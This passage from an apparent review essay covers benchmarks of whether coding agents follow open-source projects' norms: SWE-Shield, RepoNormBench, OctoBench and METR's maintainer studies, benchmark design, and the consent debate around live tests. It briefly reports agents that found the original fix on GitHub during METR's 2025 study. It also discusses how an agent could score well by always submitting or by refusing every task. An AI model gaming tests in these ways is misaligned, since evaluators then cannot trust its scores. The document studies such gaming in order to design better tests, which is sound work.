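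Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints. Yu and colleagues measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The highest value for any agent was 0.12, and none of the associations was statistically significant. Mistakes by the judges could make the measured association weaker than the true one, but by a rough calculation the highest true value would still be below 0.2 even if a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

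One Django constraint shows why the two scores can differ. Under this constraint, code that locks a file must catch only the error that means the file is already locked. An agent's patch instead caught every operating-system error, which could change how existing programs behave.

Agents also revised their patches after receiving the constraints for each issue. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of issues with a violation fell from 37.15% to 30.80%. That share stayed above 30% for every agent in this experiment, and only GPT-5 passed more tests after revising.

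Some of these violations may be unfair to the agent. Some of the constraints come from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue, and the agent received the code as it was before that review. If the reviewers chose one of several sound designs, an agent that chose another could be marked as violating a constraint. The remaining constraints come from other pull requests, but the researchers selected them for their similarity to the accepted fix.

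The scores also lack a human baseline. Yu and colleagues noticed that some fixes the maintainers had accepted did not fully meet the relevant constraints either, but they left measuring this to future research. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell how far a score of 40% falls below an ordinary contributor's.

### The norm compliance rate

He and colleagues published RepoNormBench in October 2026 along with RepoNorm. Its 160 norms come from the projects' documents, settings, code and tests, and about eight apply to the average task. Programs check whether the agent's solution complies with each one. The norm compliance rate is

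NCR = (1/|T|) × Σ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Fᵢ)

where T is the set of tasks with at least one decided norm, and Pᵢ and Fᵢ are the numbers of norms that the solution to task i satisfies and breaks.

Suppose two norms apply to one task, and the agent satisfies both. Eleven norms apply to a second task. The agent satisfies five and breaks five, and the program can't decide the last one, so it isn't counted. The tasks score 2/2 = 100% and 5/10 = 50%, and the compliance rate is their average, 75%. Pooling the decided norms from both tasks would give 7/12, or 58%.

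The formula weights every task equally, so a task with many norms can't dominate the result. It also weights every norm within a task equally, however much the maintainers care about it. The Jinja patch that passed 171 functional checks gets credit for its tests and updated documentation and loses only a fraction of its score for the missing changelog entry, although a reviewer would probably send it back. He and colleagues therefore also report joint success, which requires a solution to pass all the functional tests and satisfy every applicable norm.

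The table compares agents given no extra guidance with agents given RepoNorm's default packages. Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, notes on changes within the code, style and type labels. Behavioral norms cover how the software runs, its public interfaces, compatibility and dependencies.

| Coding model | Contribution norms | Behavioral norms | All norms | Joint success, of 121 tasks |
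|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.82% → 49.19% | 96.46% → 96.03% | 65.58% → 72.64% | 4 → 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.15% → 43.39% | 94.75% → 93.77% | 63.93% → 68.67% | 3 → 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.28% → 33.28% | 87.60% → 90.28% | 57.61% → 63.38% | 1 → 2 |

Nearly all the improvement was in contribution norms. Agents already followed most behavioral norms, presumably because a feature that works usually has to respect them. Compliance with norms that the task description did not state explicitly rose by about 6 to 9 percentage points. General code documentation generated by another system did not consistently raise compliance, so the benefit probably came from stating the norms and not just from giving agents more to read.

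Joint success remained rare, and its increase was not statistically significant. All three coding models were small, and larger models might do considerably better.

He et al. tested their checking programs on patches they had written to comply with or break particular norms. The programs accepted all the compliant patches and caught 302 of 341 planted violations. The 39 they missed all involved misleading documentation, because the programs check whether a patch changes the right document, not whether the new text is true.

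### Checklists written by a model

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents obey everything they are told during a task. Its 217 tasks average about 33 yes-or-no checks each. GPT-5.1 wrote the checks from the instructions and from records of an agent attempting the task, and people reviewed them. In an audit of a sample, more than 95% of the checks were clear, grounded in the evidence and free of conflicts or duplicates. Three models, including GPT-5.1, judged what the agents did, but the audit did not cover their verdicts.

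The eight models tested satisfied 80% to 86% of the checks on average, but fully complied on only 10% to 28% of tasks. Many of the checks concern the harness's own instructions or the correct use of its tools, and only 54% of tasks involve a project's instruction file. The scores therefore measure general obedience more than compliance with any project's norms, and they don't measure compliance with unwritten norms at all.

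Ding and colleagues tested conflicting instructions in a set of 32 cases, separate from the main test. When a project's file contradicted the user, the models followed the user 67% to 96% of the time. An agent that scores high on the main test may therefore still disregard a project's rules when they conflict with the user's instructions.

### Asking living maintainers

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four current maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, to review 296 agent patches for issues from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers worked in private copies of their projects and did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

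METR also had maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only about 68%, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. After this adjustment, the agents scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than on tests. But with only 47 patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty.

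Maintainers rejected some patches for reasons unrelated to norms, such as failing to fix the bug or breaking other code. METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, so the reviews were lenient in that respect. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and agents could not respond to reviews.

The baseline may be low because standards have risen since the projects merged those patches, because the maintainers lacked the automated checks they usually rely on, or because they disagree with the colleagues who made the original decisions. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so their results don't distinguish each project's norms from its reviewer's taste.

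### Where each measure gets its norms

| Measure | Source of the norms | Judge of the patch | Evidence on the judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Shield | Past reviewers, as summarized by models | Three models | Matched people's verdicts 80.8% of the time |
| RepoNormBench | Documents, settings, code and tests, as interpreted by researchers with help from models | Programs | Caught 302 of 341 planted violations |
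| OctoBench | Instructions, turned into checks by a model | Three models | No comparison with people's verdicts |
| METR, 2025 | METR's staff | METR's staff | None |
| METR, 2026 | Living maintainers | The same maintainers | Accepted 68% of human patches already merged |

The 80.8% comes from a sample of 318 patches. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 for it, but the two figures are inconsistent. Together they would imply that chance produces only 7% agreement, and with three possible verdicts one would expect about a third or more.

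At least two of their three judges agreed in 95.25% of cases, and OctoBench's judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order. Neither result shows that the judges were right. In Zarzycki's study of instruction files, models agreed with each other much more than with a person.

An error rate of about one in five matters less for comparing two agents on hundreds of issues than for telling a contributor that a particular patch breaks a norm. It would also matter more if the errors clustered in projects with unusual norms, where a judge might apply the norms common to most projects instead. Yu and colleagues did not report agreement by project, so we don't know whether the errors cluster this way.

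### Testing agents on opposite norms

A benchmark with reliable judges can still reward an agent for habits that happen to suit most of the benchmark's projects. Pairing projects with opposite norms would expose this. For example, one project could require agents to name themselves in commit messages, and an otherwise similar one could forbid it. An agent that always names itself would be right half the time, but it would score zero if it got credit only for satisfying both projects in a pair.

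The test should also use projects that were not in the models' training data. Django and pytest are so well known that a model may have memorized their norms instead of inferring them. Holding back individual tasks would not be enough, because tasks from one project share most of their norms. One remedy is to copy a known project and reverse a norm throughout its code and documents, so that an agent relying on memory breaks the new norm. Web searches can also spoil a test. In its 2025 study, METR had to discard runs in which the agent found the original fix on GitHub.

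Some tasks should require the agent to submit nothing, such as when an issue is reserved for newcomers. SWE-Shield, RepoNormBench and METR's studies contain no such tasks, so they don't penalize an agent that always submits. Each of these tasks needs to be paired with a nearly identical task in which the agent is welcome to submit. Otherwise, an agent could score well by refusing every task.

Tests also need norms that change partway through, as Matplotlib's did when it banned agents from posting. A test could make a similar change between two tasks and count how many times the agent still submits under the old rule. This would be especially useful for agents that keep notes from earlier sessions. As a control, the test could include a proposed but unmerged rule, which the agent should not follow yet. RepoNormBench uses 14 versions of its six projects, but no task has norms that change while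 the agent is working.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a test covers ten projects. Eight have common norms and 40 tasks each, and two have unusual norms and 10 tasks each. Agent A has habits that suit the common norms, while Agent B works out each project's norms with moderate success.

| | Compliance in the eight projects | Compliance in the other two | Average over projects | Average over tasks |
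|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 86% |
| Agent B | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Averaging over projects makes the agents look equally good, and averaging over tasks makes Agent A look better. But maintainers of the two unusual projects would see four out of five of Agent A's contributions break their norms.

In METR's 2026 study, the gap between tests and maintainers averaged 24.2 points, but it was 18.3 for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. RepoNormBench's paper reports no compliance figures by project, so a similar spread could be hidden there.

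A project needs enough tasks for its score to be reliable, and the smallest project in RepoNormBench has only nine. An agent that succeeded on all nine could still have a true success rate as low as 66%, and the lowest score among many small projects will often be low partly by chance. A benchmark with fewer projects and more tasks in each would give more reliable scores for each project, but would represent fewer kinds of community. With a fixed budget, it seems better to choose projects that differ from each other than to add further popular projects that work alike.

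### Live tests and consent

The most realistic test would be to submit agents' work to real projects and count how much gets merged. Peralta and colleagues found that many rejections have no visible reason, so the results would be hard to interpret. The test would also make maintainers its subjects, whether or not they had agreed to take part.

The best-known case of doing this without consent did not involve AI. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches to Linux kernel developers under false identities, according to the official investigation's timeline, which Machek (2021) quotes in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. The researchers tried to slip in bugs to expose weaknesses in how the project reviews patches, and they called the patches "hypocrite commits".

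Five patches came from two fake accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another failed to introduce its intended bug. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because they had spotted the bug.

The researchers apologized in April 2021 and later withdrew their paper. In their letter, quoted by Greg KH (2021) in *Re: An open letter to the Linux community*, they admitted that they should have obtained permission. They had not asked because they believed it would put the maintainers on guard.

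None of the three bugs got into the kernel, but the experiment still made a good deal of extra work for the project. The Linux Foundation's advisory board reviewed every known patch the paper's authors had previously contributed to the kernel, according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologized for the extra work and called the research project "inappropriately designed". One of the researchers who had first raised concerns with the conference argued in a comment on LWN that wasting people's time without their consent is itself a harm. Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reports that the foundation asked the university to make sure future experiments on people normally have their consent.

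This reasoning also applies to agents' pull requests, even harmless ones, because somebody has to read them. It does not rule out blind tests. The maintainers in METR's study knew they were taking part and were paid, but they did not know who had written each patch. A project could similarly agree to receive a limited number of test submissions over several months without knowing which ones they were, as long as someone made sure none were merged by accident.

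ContribArena is a platform for evaluating agents on the whole process of contributing. Its developer, qWaitCrypto, writes in *I built ContribArena* that during internal testing, agents may open real pull requests only in the developer's own repositories and must work in modes that post nothing elsewhere, to avoid burdening open source communities with low-quality submissions. The developer also asks whether acceptance by maintainers is too noisy to use as a score.

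The restriction protects strangers, but it means that the person running the test also decides what to accept. Such a test can show whether an agent can complete the process, but not whether it can adapt to a community it doesn't know. Tests with consenting projects would measure that better, but projects that ban agents are unlikely to volunteer. To include their norms, researchers would probably have to pay some of their maintainers to review patches in private copies, as METR did.
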